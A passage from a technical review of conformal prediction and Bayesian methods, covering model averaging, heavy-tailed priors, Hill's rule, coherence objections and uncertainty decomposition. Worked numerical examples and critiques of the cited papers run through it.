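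That test could not show much about how the scores differ. The data had no inputs, so all cases shared one predictive distribution, and the density and its shortfall from the peak ranked them identically. The difference is clearer with the laboratory's two instruments, whose errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Suppose each instrument takes half of the readings, the records name the instrument used, and the model has both variances right. With a large calibration set, the 90 per cent intervals are as follows.

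| Score | Half-width, precise instrument | Coverage | Half-width, noisy instrument | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the predictive mean | 2.56 | 100 per cent | 2.56 | 80 per cent |
| Distance outside the central interval | 0.82 | 90 per cent | 3.29 | 90 per cent |
| Predictive density | 1.08 | 97 per cent | 2.75 | 83 per cent |
| Shortfall from the peak density | 0.64 | 80 per cent | Infinite | 100 per cent |

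The density score gives the shortest intervals on average, but it covers the noisy readings less often. The shortfall score fails because the noisy instrument's density peaks at only 0.2, so its shortfall can never exceed 0.2. Because the threshold is about 0.45, the set includes every possible outcome of the noisy instrument.

In the test on counts, stronger priors reduced the coverage of the ordinary Bayesian sets below 90 per cent. The conformal sets kept their coverage above 90 per cent but became wider when the prior disagreed with the data. For example, if errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and a bad prior moves the predictive mean three units from the truth, the 90 per cent half-width grows from 1.64 to about 4.28. The extra width grows without limit as the shift increases.

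### Borrowing strength from other areas

Official statisticians often need predictions for districts with only a few observations. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (2024), Bersson and Hoff learn a prior from the other districts and then run full conformal prediction within the district of interest. Their working model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The prior does not depend on the order of the district's own cases, so coverage is at least 1 − α in each district whose cases are exchangeable.

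Deliu and Liseo reproduce the formula for the interval. Let μ be the prior mean, w the number of observations that the prior is worth, and S the sum of the district's n outcomes. For each outcome yᵢ, compute

g(yᵢ) = [2(wμ + S)/(w + n + 1) − yᵢ] / [1 − 2/(w + n + 1)]

Each outcome yᵢ has a partner, which is the candidate equally far from the updated mean on the other side. The interval runs from the kth smallest to the kth largest of the 2n outcomes and partners, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

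For the four outcomes 1, 2, 4 and 5 with α = 0.2, k is 1, so the interval runs from the smallest of the eight numbers to the largest.

| Prior | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No prior information | −0.33 to 6.33 | 6.67 |
| Mean 3, worth four observations | 0.43 to 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Mean 13, worth four observations | 1 to 17 | 16 |

Good information from the neighbours shortens the interval by almost a quarter. A district that differs from its neighbours by ten units gets an interval more than twice as long as it would with no prior. Coverage is 80 per cent in all three cases if the outcomes have a continuous distribution.

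The method works best for outcomes that are roughly normal, with explanatory variables recorded only for whole areas. Deliu and Liseo regard counts and individual-level variables as open problems. They give a similar formula for counts, but as printed it appears to leave out the candidate's own effect on the predictive mean. With Jeffreys' prior and past counts of 1, 2, 4 and 5 out of 20, the printed formula gives an 80 per cent set from 1 to 5, while trying every candidate in turn gives 0 to 6.

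### Averaging over several models

An analyst with several candidate models could build a conformal set from each and keep the outcomes that most of the sets contain. But majority voting of this kind guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, avoid this loss by combining the scores before ranking them. The name stands for conformal Bayesian model averaging. The score of case i is

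Σₖ P(Mₖ | D⁺) pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺)

where D⁺ again includes the candidate, pₖ is the predictive density under model Mₖ, and P(Mₖ | D⁺) is that model's posterior probability. To update the probabilities for a new candidate, the method multiplies each one by the density that the model gave the candidate, and rescales. No refitting is necessary. The weighted average is itself the predictive density of one larger Bayesian model, in which the choice of model is another unknown, so the usual rank argument gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α.

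If the true model is one of the candidates, the average size of the sets converges to that of conformal Bayes with the true model. In a simulation with a quadratic curve and 60 training cases, the 80 per cent intervals had an average length of 0.535, compared with 0.534 for conformal Bayes with the true model and 0.577 with the worst of the three candidates.

In another simulation, none of the 11 candidate models was true. With 60 training cases, Bhagwat and colleagues report an average length of 2.63 for the combined method and 2.67 for the best single conformal model. This difference is well within the standard errors of about 0.09, and the combined method also had slightly lower coverage. Averaging therefore did about as well as choosing the best model, which is useful to an analyst who does not know which model is best. On housing data from California, majority voting gave intervals 8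 to 15 per cent longer.

When no candidate model is true, the weight goes to the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in ordinary model averaging. That model need not give the shortest conformal sets. Suppose the outcome is x plus an error, and both are standard normal. One candidate has the right regression line but fixes the error's standard deviation at 0.3. The other ignores x but has the right overall variance of 2. The divergence is about 3.9 for the first and 0.35 for the second, so the second gets nearly all the weight. Its 90 per cent interval has a half-width of 2.33. Conformal calibration would have corrected for the first model's understated variance and given a half-width of 1.64.

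The same averaging can limit the damage from a bad prior if the list also includes the model with a vague prior. Suppose the laboratory lists its model once with the prior N(0, 1) and once with a prior standard deviation of 100. If nine readings average 2, the posterior odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the narrow prior. If they average 10, the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the vague prior, and the narrow prior has almost no influence on the interval. Averaging does not help if every model on the list has the same bad prior.

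### Limiting the length when the prior is wrong

A heavy-tailed prior gives the same protection within a single model. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues start from an already fitted predictor f̂ and apply a Bayesian model only to its residuals y − f̂(x) on the calibration cases. Under the prior, the average residual is probably near zero, but the heavy tails allow for a large bias. Full conformal prediction on the residuals then gives the usual marginal coverage.

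If the predictor is unbiased, the best simple score is a residual's distance from zero. If it is badly biased, distance from the average residual works much better because it corrects the bias. But with few calibration cases the average is noisy, so using it lengthens the intervals when there is no bias. The score based on the heavy-tailed prior shifts from the first toward the second as the evidence of bias grows. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that this score approaches distance from the average as the average residual becomes very large.

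They also give a version with a simple formula. The score is a residual's distance from a·r̄, where r̄ is the average of the other residuals and s² is their variance, and

a = max(0, 1 − s²/(n r̄²))

With ten other residuals and s = 1, an average of 0.2 is less than one standard error from zero, so a is 0 and the method makes no correction. The correction is 0.9 for an average of 1 and 4.98 for an average of 5. For the laboratory's nine readings around 100, with the prediction fixed at zero, this score gives an 80 per cent interval of about 98.4 to 101.7, compared with 76.4 to 101.1 from conformal Bayes with the prior N(0, 1).

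In one experiment, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues trained a random forest to predict age from face photographs of people aged 18 to 50. They then calibrated and tested it either on the same age range or on people over 50. The table gives the average widths of the 90 per cent intervals, on the study's own scale, when ten faces were used for calibration.

| Score | Ages 18 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
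| Distance from zero | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Distance from the average residual | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Normal prior on the average residual | 3.45 | 5.02 |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 3.44 | 2.86 |
| Simple formula | 3.50 | 2.90 |

The normal prior has as much weight as the ten calibration faces, so it corrects only about half of the bias. The heavy-tailed prior does almost as well as the best score in the first column and slightly better than any other in the second. Its advantage over distance from the average depends on having little data, since both give a width of about 3.14 with 50 calibration faces aged 18 to 50.

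The protection covers only bias in the average. It does not help if the prior is wrong about the spread or shape of the residuals, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues acknowledge. The interval also has the same width at every input.

### A guarantee for most calibration sets

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) controls training-conditional coverage instead of marginal coverage. The method requires coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a share 1 − β of calibration sets, where β is the tolerable probability of a calibration set that gives lower coverage. The posterior comes from separate training data, and the score is the negative log predictive density.

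To choose a threshold, the method gives the calibration cases and one imaginary miss random weights that add up to 1. It accepts a threshold if the misses' total weight is at most α in at least 1 − β of the random draws. For independent cases from one distribution, this amounts to the same Beta calculation that gives the coverage of a single calibration set.

With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.2, ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 81st smallest score. Average coverage is 80.2 per cent, but only 54 per cent of calibration sets give coverage of at least 80 per cent. With β = 0.2, the new rule uses the 84th smallest score, which raises average coverage to 83 per cent and the share of calibration sets with at least 80 per cent coverage to 81 per cent.

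Wu and colleagues describe their method as minimising the average set size subject to this guarantee, but they also prove that the lowest acceptable threshold always gives the smallest sets, because raising the threshold can only add outcomes to a set. They estimate the average size with Bayesian quadrature, which uses a probability model to estimate integrals. This step has no effect on validity.

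Their most striking result comes from a test in which the outcome was near x or near x + 4 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each value. The mean set size was 4.82 for ordinary split conformal prediction with residuals and 2.07 for their method. Nearly all of this difference arises because a single 80 per cent interval has to include the gap between the two values, so it must be at least about 4.67 long. Two separate pieces, each extending 1.28 standard deviations on either side of a value, have a total length of 2.05. An earlier method by Snell and Griffiths had a mean size of 2.06 with the same density score, so the improvement comes from the score, not the choice of threshold. It also depends on the model, because fitting a single normal distribution would give one long interval again, even with the same threshold rule.

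In this test, 80 per cent of trials reached the target coverage, as intended. The comparison with ordinary split conformal prediction is less reliable, because the baseline's average coverage was 76 per cent, below the target. Wu and colleagues attribute the baseline's low success rate to the heavy tails of the two-peaked distribution, but the marginal guarantee holds for every distribution. The shortfall is too large to be chance, which suggests an error in the baseline.

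They also repeated the diabetes experiment with the bad noise prior. The nominal 80 per cent credible intervals had 49.2 per cent coverage, and the conformal intervals had 80.0 per cent. The conformal intervals had an average width of 1.87 with either prior. But these results do not support the stronger guarantee. With about 77 calibration patients and β = 0.2, the rule should use the 66th smallest score, which gives average coverage of about 85 per cent. An average of 80 per cent implies that only around half of the calibration sets reached the target. In the appendix, average coverage is 80.8 per cent at the much looser setting β = 0.6, so the main experiment may not have applied the rule as described.

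### Coverage under the posterior

Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo introduced conformalized Bayesian inference in 2025. It uses conformal ranking to summarise the posterior distribution of an unknown that has no natural scale and so can't be given a meaningful interval. One example is a partition, a division of items into groups. Ten items have 115,975 possible partitions.

The method treats random draws from the posterior as the past cases and a further draw as the new case. It scores each partition by its similarity to the draws, and the region contains the partitions with high enough scores. If the draws are exchangeable, the region contains a further draw with probability at least 1 − α, by the rank argument. The analyst doesn't need a formula for the posterior or an assumption about its shape.

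This guarantee applies to the posterior, not to the true partition. In the laboratory example with the wrong error variance, the 90 per cent credible interval for θ had only 59 per cent coverage. A conformal interval built from many draws of the same posterior would also contain 90 per cent of the posterior probability, and if it had the same shape, its coverage would be just as poor.

A bad prior can do even more harm. With the prior N(0, 1) and nine readings that average 100, the posterior for θ is N(90, 0.1). The 90 per cent region is about 90 ± 0.52, which is far from the readings. More posterior draws would only approximate this wrong region more precisely, because the method never compares the model with a held-out outcome.

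| Method | Assumes | Guarantees | Cost of a bad prior | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal Bayes | Exchangeable calibration and new cases | Marginal coverage | Longer sets, without limit | Fewer cases for the posterior; strong dependence on the score |
| Small-area conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases within each area; a prior from other areas | Coverage in each area | Longer sets, without limit | Infinite intervals at high levels in very small areas |
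| Conformal Bayesian model averaging | Exchangeable past and new cases | Marginal coverage | Small if the list includes a vague prior | May favour a model with longer sets |
| Robust Bayes-assisted prediction | Exchangeable calibration and new cases; a fixed predictor | Marginal coverage | Limited to about the length without a prior | Corrects only the average error; same width at every input |
| Bayesian threshold selection | Independent cases from one distribution | Coverage of at least 1 − α for a share 1 − β of calibration sets | Longer sets if the prior changes the ranking | Short sets need a good model; mixed experimental support |
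| Conformalized Bayesian inference | Exchangeable posterior draws | At least 1 − α probability of containing a further draw | A region that may exclude the truth | No protection from a wrong model |

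## Whether a conformal set can be used as a degree of belief

A hospital with a 90 per cent conformal set would like to be 90 per cent confident that this patient's length of stay lies in it, to revise that confidence as new information arrives, and to bet on it. Exchangeability justifies the 90 per cent figure before the data are observed, but it does not settle whether the hospital should keep that figure afterwards. Statisticians debated the same question long before conformal prediction existed, when they discussed a rule for predicting the next observation from the ranks of past ones.

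### Jeffreys's rule for a third measurement

In 1939 Harold Jeffreys considered how to predict a third measurement from two. Before any measurements are made, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest. Jeffreys kept these probabilities after seeing the first two. If those are 1 and 4, the third has probability 1/3 each of falling below 1, between 1 and 4, and above 4. In 1968 Bruce Hill extended the rule to n past observations, which divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. The next observation has probability 1/(n + 1) of falling in each interval.

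Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, points out that an ordinary Bayesian model gives the same answer for two measurements. The model assumes normal data, with flat priors on the mean and on the logarithm of the standard deviation. The posterior predictive distribution for the third measurement is then a Student t distribution with one degree of freedom, centred at 2.5 with scale 2.6. The probability that the third measurement falls between 1 and 4 is (2/π) × arctan(1/√3), which equals 1/3.

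The flat priors make the size of the gap uninformative, because an analyst who knows nothing about the scale can't tell whether a gap of 3 is wide or narrow. In the earlier example of uniform data on an interval of length 1, the analyst knows the scale, so the probability that the next value falls in the gap is the gap's length, not 1/3. Hill recommended his rule for data on a "rubbery" scale, where the order of the values is meaningful but the distances between them are not.

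R. A. Fisher objected to Jeffreys's version because, according to Datta and colleagues, he thought such probabilities described only frequencies under repetition, not coherent degrees of belief. Yet Hill credits Fisher with a version of the same rule, based on Fisher's "fiducial" argument, which also takes a probability that holds before the data are seen and applies it afterward.

### From conformal ranks to gap probabilities

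Datta and colleagues show how conformal prediction reproduces the gaps when there are no inputs and the score is the outcome itself. With past measurements of 1 and 4, a candidate below 1 has a p-value of 1, a candidate between 1 and 4 has a p-value of 2/3, and a candidate above 4 has a p-value of 1/3. The p-value drops by 1/3 at each past measurement and is constant elsewhere.

A conformal predictive distribution turns these steps into probabilities. If a candidate exceeds k of the n past outcomes, its cumulative probability is (k + τ)/(n + 1), where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, the cumulative probability of the true outcome is uniformly distributed, so outcomes fall below the distribution's 10 per cent point 10 per cent of the time. Each gap has probability 1/(n + 1), as in Hill's rule.

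The coverage guarantee concerns only the set, so reading the steps as a person's probabilities is an extra assumption. Datta and colleagues call this assumption a bridge and stress that conformal prediction doesn't require it.

### The Lane–Sudderth objection

The objection uses coherence, which rules out a guaranteed loss from bets, and two other properties of a person's probabilities, countable additivity and conglomerability. Probabilities are countably additive if the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. Probabilities are conglomerable if the overall probability of an event always lies between its lowest and highest probabilities across a list of cases. For example, someone who would give rain at least 60 per cent whatever the wind direction must give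 it at least 60 per cent before knowing the direction.

Hill proved that no countably additive distribution for exchangeable data without ties can satisfy his rule exactly. One past observation is enough to show why. The rule then requires Y₂ to exceed Y₁ with probability ½, whatever the value of Y₁. Let q be the probability that Y₁ exceeds a threshold t. The probability that Y₁ exceeds t and Y₂ is larger still is q/2. By exchangeability, the same is true with Y₁ and Y₂ swapped. Both observations therefore exceed t with probability q, the same as for Y₁ alone, so the probability that t separates them is zero. This holds for every rational t, and a rational number lies between any two distinct values, so countable additivity implies that Y₁ and Y₂ are equal with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption of no ties.

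This holds for every threshold. If the two observations differ, some fraction lies between them. All the fractions can be put in an infinite list, so by countable additivity the zero probabilities for these thresholds add up to zero. The two observations therefore differ with probability zero, which contradicts the assumption of no ties.

The last step fails under finite additivity. Lane and Sudderth (1978) proved in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference* that finitely additive distributions can satisfy Hill's rule for all n. In *Coherent Predictions are Strategic*, Lane and Sudderth (1985) showed that a predictor must also obey a general law of total probability to avoid a sure loss. Someone whose beliefs satisfy both the rule and this law is certain that the two observations differ, but also certain, for each fraction, that it does not separate them. They would give away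 a ticket that pays 50 pence if the first fraction on a list of all fractions separates the observations, another that pays 25 pence for the second, and so on. Some fraction lies between any two different numbers, so at least one ticket must pay. Giving away the whole infinite collection therefore guarantees a loss, although giving away any finite number of the tickets does not.

Datta and colleagues credit Lane and Sudderth with proving that any finitely additive exchangeable distribution that satisfies the rule at every n fails conglomerability, so someone who bets according to it loses to a countable collection of bets. Hill credits them with proving that the rule is coherent in de Finetti's sense, so its user cannot be made a sure loser. Both accounts can be true because de Finetti's standard allows only finitely many bets at once.

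The objection also concerns exact agreement with the rule. If the errors are normal with variance 1 and the prior for their mean has a standard deviation of 100, then after a first reading of 100 the probability that the second is larger is 49.7 per cent, where the rule gives 50. Few users would notice the difference, and this prior is countably additive and coherent by any standard.

### What the 2025 theorems assume

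Datta and colleagues present five main results that separate conformal prediction from Bayesian prediction. Only the first is directly about conformal sets.

| Result | Premises | Conclusion | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the mix of inputs | Noise varies with the input; all cases share one threshold | The set at a given input can change although the outcome's distribution there does not | Conformal sets |
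| Failure of conglomerability | Equal gap probabilities at every n; one exchangeable, finitely additive distribution | Countably many bets guarantee a loss | The added probability reading |
| No countably additive distribution | Equal gap probabilities at every n; exchangeability | No such distribution exists | The added probability reading |
| Rare agreement with Bayes | A fixed way of turning conformal output into distributions; the method ignores some feature of the data | Methods that are both conformal and Bayesian are topologically rare | The added probability reading |
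| Loss of information | The user sees only a summary that omits relevant information | Some decisions turn out worse than with the full data | Any such summary, including ranks |

In the example for the first result, the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x, and the model correctly predicts 0 everywhere. In one population x is uniform between 0 and 1, and in the other it follows a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which favours small values. With a large calibration set, the 90 per cent interval is ±2.51 in the first population and ±2.13 in the second. At x = 0.5 they cover 91 and 84 per cent of outcomes. A degree of belief about a case with x = 0.5 should not depend on how common other values of x are, so these intervals cannot both express 90 per cent confidence about that case.

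A Bayesian who wrongly assumes constant noise has the same fault and gets almost the same two intervals, because the fitted variance also depends on the mix of inputs. But dividing the residuals by 1 + x gives a conformal interval of ±2.47 at x = 0.5 in both populations. The theorem shows only that conformal sets can depend on the mix of inputs. Reusing a threshold in a population with a different mix is a separate problem, because the coverage guarantee may no longer hold.

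The results on conglomerability and countable additivity apply to a system of predictions at every sample size. Datta and colleagues accept that the equal gap probabilities are legitimate at any single sample size n, so a hospital can use these probabilities once without contradicting the theorems.

The result that conformal methods are topologically rare is weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses only the fact that these methods ignore some feature of the past data, which confines them to a small part of the space of all prediction rules. Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data ignore the order of the cases, so they are rare by the same argument.

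Datta and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with normal data whose mean is either −a or a. The order in which large and small readings arrive carries no information about the mean. With a = 1 and four readings of variance 1, a user who sees only the ranks must guess, while one who sees the readings can use their average to pick the right mean about 98 per cent of the time. A conformal set contains more information than the ranks, since its ends are computed from the actual readings. The warning about lost information therefore applies mainly to someone who discards the data and keeps only the set.

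### Bayesian uses of Hill's rule

The impossibility results require exchangeability, which an analyst can give up. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026) give it up in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, where they model only the future observations, given the data already seen. They do not present their work as a reply to Datta and colleagues.

Their method takes outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses one of the gaps at random, draws the next value uniformly from it, adds that value to the data, and repeats. After thousands of steps, the simulated data set gives one possible value for the population mean or any other statistic. Running the simulation many times gives a posterior distribution for that statistic without a prior. Bissiri and colleagues prove that the predictive distributions converge as the simulation continues, which makes the sequence asymptotically exchangeable.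 The early values are not exchangeable, because the second is less likely than the first to fall in the middle of an original gap. The user gets probabilities that can be updated but has to assume a bounded scale and a uniform distribution within each gap.

Snell and Griffiths interpret split conformal prediction in Bayesian terms in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025). Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral from a limited number of evaluations. Here the integral is the average loss over new cases, and the evaluations are the losses on the calibration cases. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the miss rate.

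The unknown quantities are the shares of new cases whose scores fall in each gap between the calibration scores. These shares have a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which treats every list of n + 1 shares that add up to 1 as equally plausible. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) draws the random weights in its threshold rule from this distribution. Hill had already proved that his rule, if it holds for all n, implies the same distribution of shares after the data are known.

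The hospital has nine calibration residuals and a threshold of 1.8 days, the eighth smallest. The share of new residuals within the threshold has a Beta(8, 2) distribution. This distribution, which earlier described how coverage varies between calibration sets, now describes the hospital's uncertainty about the coverage of this particular threshold. The threshold has a 56 per cent probability of covering at least 80 per cent of new patients. The mean of the distribution is 0.8, so the next patient's residual has an 80 per cent probability of being within the threshold, given these nine residuals.

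The hospital can have the 90 per cent degree of belief it wanted only if it knows nothing more about the patient or the scale of the errors. If it recognises a patient whose stay the model usually underestimates by three days, it can no longer be 90 per cent confident that the set contains the length of that stay.

### Upper and lower probabilities

Another response is to accept that the data determine only a range of probabilities. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) builds on Hill's rule and describes a method that gives each gap probability 1/(n + 1) but assumes nothing about how that probability is distributed within the gap. After measurements of 1 and 4, the probability that the third exceeds 5 is then between 0 and 1/3. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) extends this approach to observations known only to lie within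 a range.

In *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (2020), Cella and Martin use conformal p-values to define upper and lower probabilities. The upper probability of a statement is the largest p-value among the outcomes that would make it true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation.

For example, the score can be the distance from the average. If the past measurements are 1 and 4, the p-value is 1 for candidates between them, 2/3 for candidates between −2 and 1 or between 4 and 7, and 1/3 for candidates further out. The table compares the resulting bounds with those from the gap method and Jeffreys's normal model.

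| Third measurement | Normal model | Gap probabilities | Conformal p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Above 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Between −2 and 7 | 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 |
| Above 7 | 1/6 | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 |

Neither set of bounds is always tighter. The p-values give a larger lower bound for the interval from −2 to 7, which is the conformal set at the two-thirds level.

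These bounds are valid in a sense that goes beyond coverage. If a statement is true, its upper probability is at least as large as the true outcome's p-value. A true statement therefore has an upper probability of 10 per cent or less in at most 10 per cent of repeated data sets, even if someone chooses the statement after seeing the data.

*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio et al., 2025) studies the credal set, the collection of all probability distributions that respect the upper bounds. It proves that the conformal set is the credal set's version of a highest-density region, meaning the smallest set that has probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set.

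The bounds also contain information that the set omits. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which three labels have p-values of 1, 0.55 and 0.08. The 90 per cent set contains the first two labels, and the lower probability of the first is 0.45. If the second label's p-value were 0.15, the set would be the same, but the lower probability of the first would rise to 0.85.

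*Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (2021) explains that this construction needs at least one candidate with a p-value equal to 1 or arbitrarily close to it. Classification problems often don't meet this condition. For the breast tumours with empty 80 per cent sets, both labels had p-values of at most 0.2, so the upper probability that each tumour was either benign or malignant would also be at most 0.2, when it should be 1.

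### Betting on the set and updating it

A lower probability can serve as the highest price a person will pay for a bet. Someone who assigns a lower probability of 1/3 to a third measurement falling between the first two would pay up to 33 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. If the data are uniform on an interval of length 1, this price is fair to someone who buys a ticket for every data set.

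A seller who knows that the data are uniform can choose to sell tickets only when the gap is shorter than 1/3. Those tickets pay out about 16 per cent of the time, so the buyer loses nearly 18 pence per ticket on average. This does not violate the conformal guarantee, which does not cover data sets chosen for having a short gap. The nominal level is a safe betting price only if the other party must commit before seeing the data.

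Updating raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the hospital's 80 per cent set runs from 3.2 to 6.8 days, and after four days the patient is still there. A Bayesian conditions the predictive distribution on a stay of more than four days. Cutting the conformal set to 4 to 6.8 days does not guarantee 80 per cent coverage among patients who stay more than four days. The hospital could recalibrate on past patients who stayed that long, but that would be a new prediction from different cases, and there may be few of them.

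Datta and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full predictive distribution for updating and decisions, and using conformal prediction as a final check on coverage. The distribution still depends on its model, so probabilities updated from it can be wrong even if the final set has the right coverage.

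## Separating lack of knowledge from noise

A prediction interval for the length of a patient's hospital stay can be wide for two reasons. Patients with identical records may stay for very different lengths of time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains even when the distribution of the outcome is known. The hospital may also have treated too few similar patients to know what is typical. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or she may estimate it at 20 per cent but be very unsure of that estimate because she has little data.

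### Two decompositions

For numerical outcomes, Bayesians usually split the variance of the posterior predictive distribution:

Var(y | x, D) = E[ Var(y | x, θ) ] + Var( E[y | x, θ] )

The outer average and outer variance on the right are both taken over the posterior for θ. The first term is the average noise variance across plausible values of θ and serves as the aleatoric part. The second term, the epistemic part, measures how much the predicted average outcome changes from one plausible θ to another.

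In the laboratory example with nine readings, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.1. Variances add but interval widths do not, so although uncertainty about θ alone would give an 80 per cent half-width of 0.41, it adds only 0.06 to the half-width from noise.

For categories, the usual measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one label is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. It splits in a similar way:

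H(y | x, D) = E[ H(y | x, θ) ] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left side is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The first term on the right is the entropy under each plausible θ, averaged over the posterior. As *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, fixing θ removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy that remains is aleatoric. The last term is the mutual information, which is how much observing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about θ on average. It is large when the plausible values of θ give confident but conflicting predictions.

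Suppose long experience shows that one drug helps exactly half of patients. A second drug is new, and is equally likely to help 10 per cent or 90 per cent of them. The predictive probability of success is 50 per cent for both drugs, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. For the first drug, all of it is aleatoric. For the second, the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits under either candidate rate, so 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. For either drug, a 90 per cent prediction set contains both success and failure.

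### A straight line through a parabola

Both formulas use the model and its posterior, not the true distribution, so a wrong model can put uncertainty in the wrong term. Suppose y = x² plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, and x is uniform between −1 and 1. An analyst fits a straight line with constant normal noise. The best line is flat, at height 1/3, because the parabola is symmetric and the average of x² is 1/3.

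The variance around this line is the variance of x² (1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089) plus the true noise variance (0.01). The fitted noise variance therefore tends to 0.099, a standard deviation of 0.31. About 90 per cent of that variance is model error. The epistemic term shrinks to zero as the posterior concentrates on the best line. With a flat prior, the terms at x = 1 are approximately as follows.

| Cases | Epistemic standard deviation | Fitted noise standard deviation | True error of the line |
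|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With unlimited data, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.85 at every x. It contains 91 per cent of outcomes overall, so checking marginal coverage does not reveal the problem. But outcomes at x = 1 centre on 1, and the interval contains only about 7 per cent of them.

The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts: the noise variance, the squared bias and the variance of the fitted prediction across data sets. At x = 1 the noise contributes 0.01 and the squared bias 0.44. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the bias is epistemic, because a better model would remove it. The usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty omit the bias, which instead inflates the estimate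 of aleatoric uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that even a neural network flexible enough to represent the parabola can have this problem, because any network trained on finite data needs some regularisation (a restraint on overfitting), which also causes bias. They tested an ensemble of ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly, with almost no noise, at small x. The networks had not learned the oscillations, and the ensemble gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, when it should have given the reverse.

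The ensemble also missed some of the variance. Its members all learned from the same data set, so they differed only in random choices such as their starting weights. Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on 20 separate data sets, with ten random starts for each data set, and the predictions of these networks varied more than those of the ensemble's members.

### What the width of a conformal set combines

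Let f(x) be the true average outcome at x. A residual is then

y − f̂(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The first bracket is noise and the second is the model's error. Conformal prediction ranks the size of their sum, so the threshold is large enough for both together but does not depend on how much each contributes.

For example, suppose two hospitals both have normal residuals with a standard deviation of one day, so both have the same 90 per cent interval of ±1.64 days. At the first, the model is perfect and all the spread is noise. At the second, the noise has a standard deviation of half a day and the rest of the spread comes from the model's errors. A perfect model would halve the second hospital's interval to ±0.82 days and would not change the first's. Jiménez and colleagues therefore regard conformal prediction as a complement to epistemic estimates, not a replacement.

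With the straight line, the conformal interval is about 1/3 ± 0.50, slightly narrower than the Bayesian one. It covers only about 5 per cent of outcomes at x = 1.

Plain residual scores give every case the same interval width, so they also do not widen the interval where data are scarce. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a rare condition, and the residuals for the rest are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one day. Even if the errors for patients with the condition are always enormous, the 90 per cent threshold rises only from 1.64 to 1.69 days, so the interval still misses all of their outcomes.

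Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, show this with simulated data that have almost no cases between x = 7 and x = 8. Plain residual intervals stay narrow there. Intervals from two methods that adjust for the estimated noise at each x also stay narrow, because these methods have too few residuals in the gap to detect the large spread.

### EPICSCORE

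Cabezas and colleagues' remedy, EPICSCORE, fits a Bayesian model to the conformal scores themselves.

1. Fit the original predictor on the training data and choose any nonconformity score s(x, y), such as the absolute residual.
2. Divide the calibration set into two parts. On the first part, fit a Bayesian model of how the score depends on x.
3. From its posterior predictive distribution, compute F(s | x), the probability that a case with input x has a score of at most s.
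4. Use s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x) as the new score, and find its threshold t on the second part in the usual way.

The prediction set contains every outcome whose original score is at most the t-quantile of the predictive distribution at x. Suppose t = 0.9 and the predictive distribution of the signed error is normal around zero, with a standard deviation of one day for common patients and two days for rare ones. The intervals are then ±1.64 and ±3.29 days. The extra width for rare patients may come from noise or from lack of data, since F combines the two.

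The second part of the calibration set is not used to fit F, so the usual marginal guarantee holds. Coverage at each input also approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows, if the predictive distribution of the scores converges to the true one. But in a region with almost no calibration cases, the interval's width depends mainly on the prior and the form of the Bayesian model, and the marginal guarantee does not ensure that either is accurate there.

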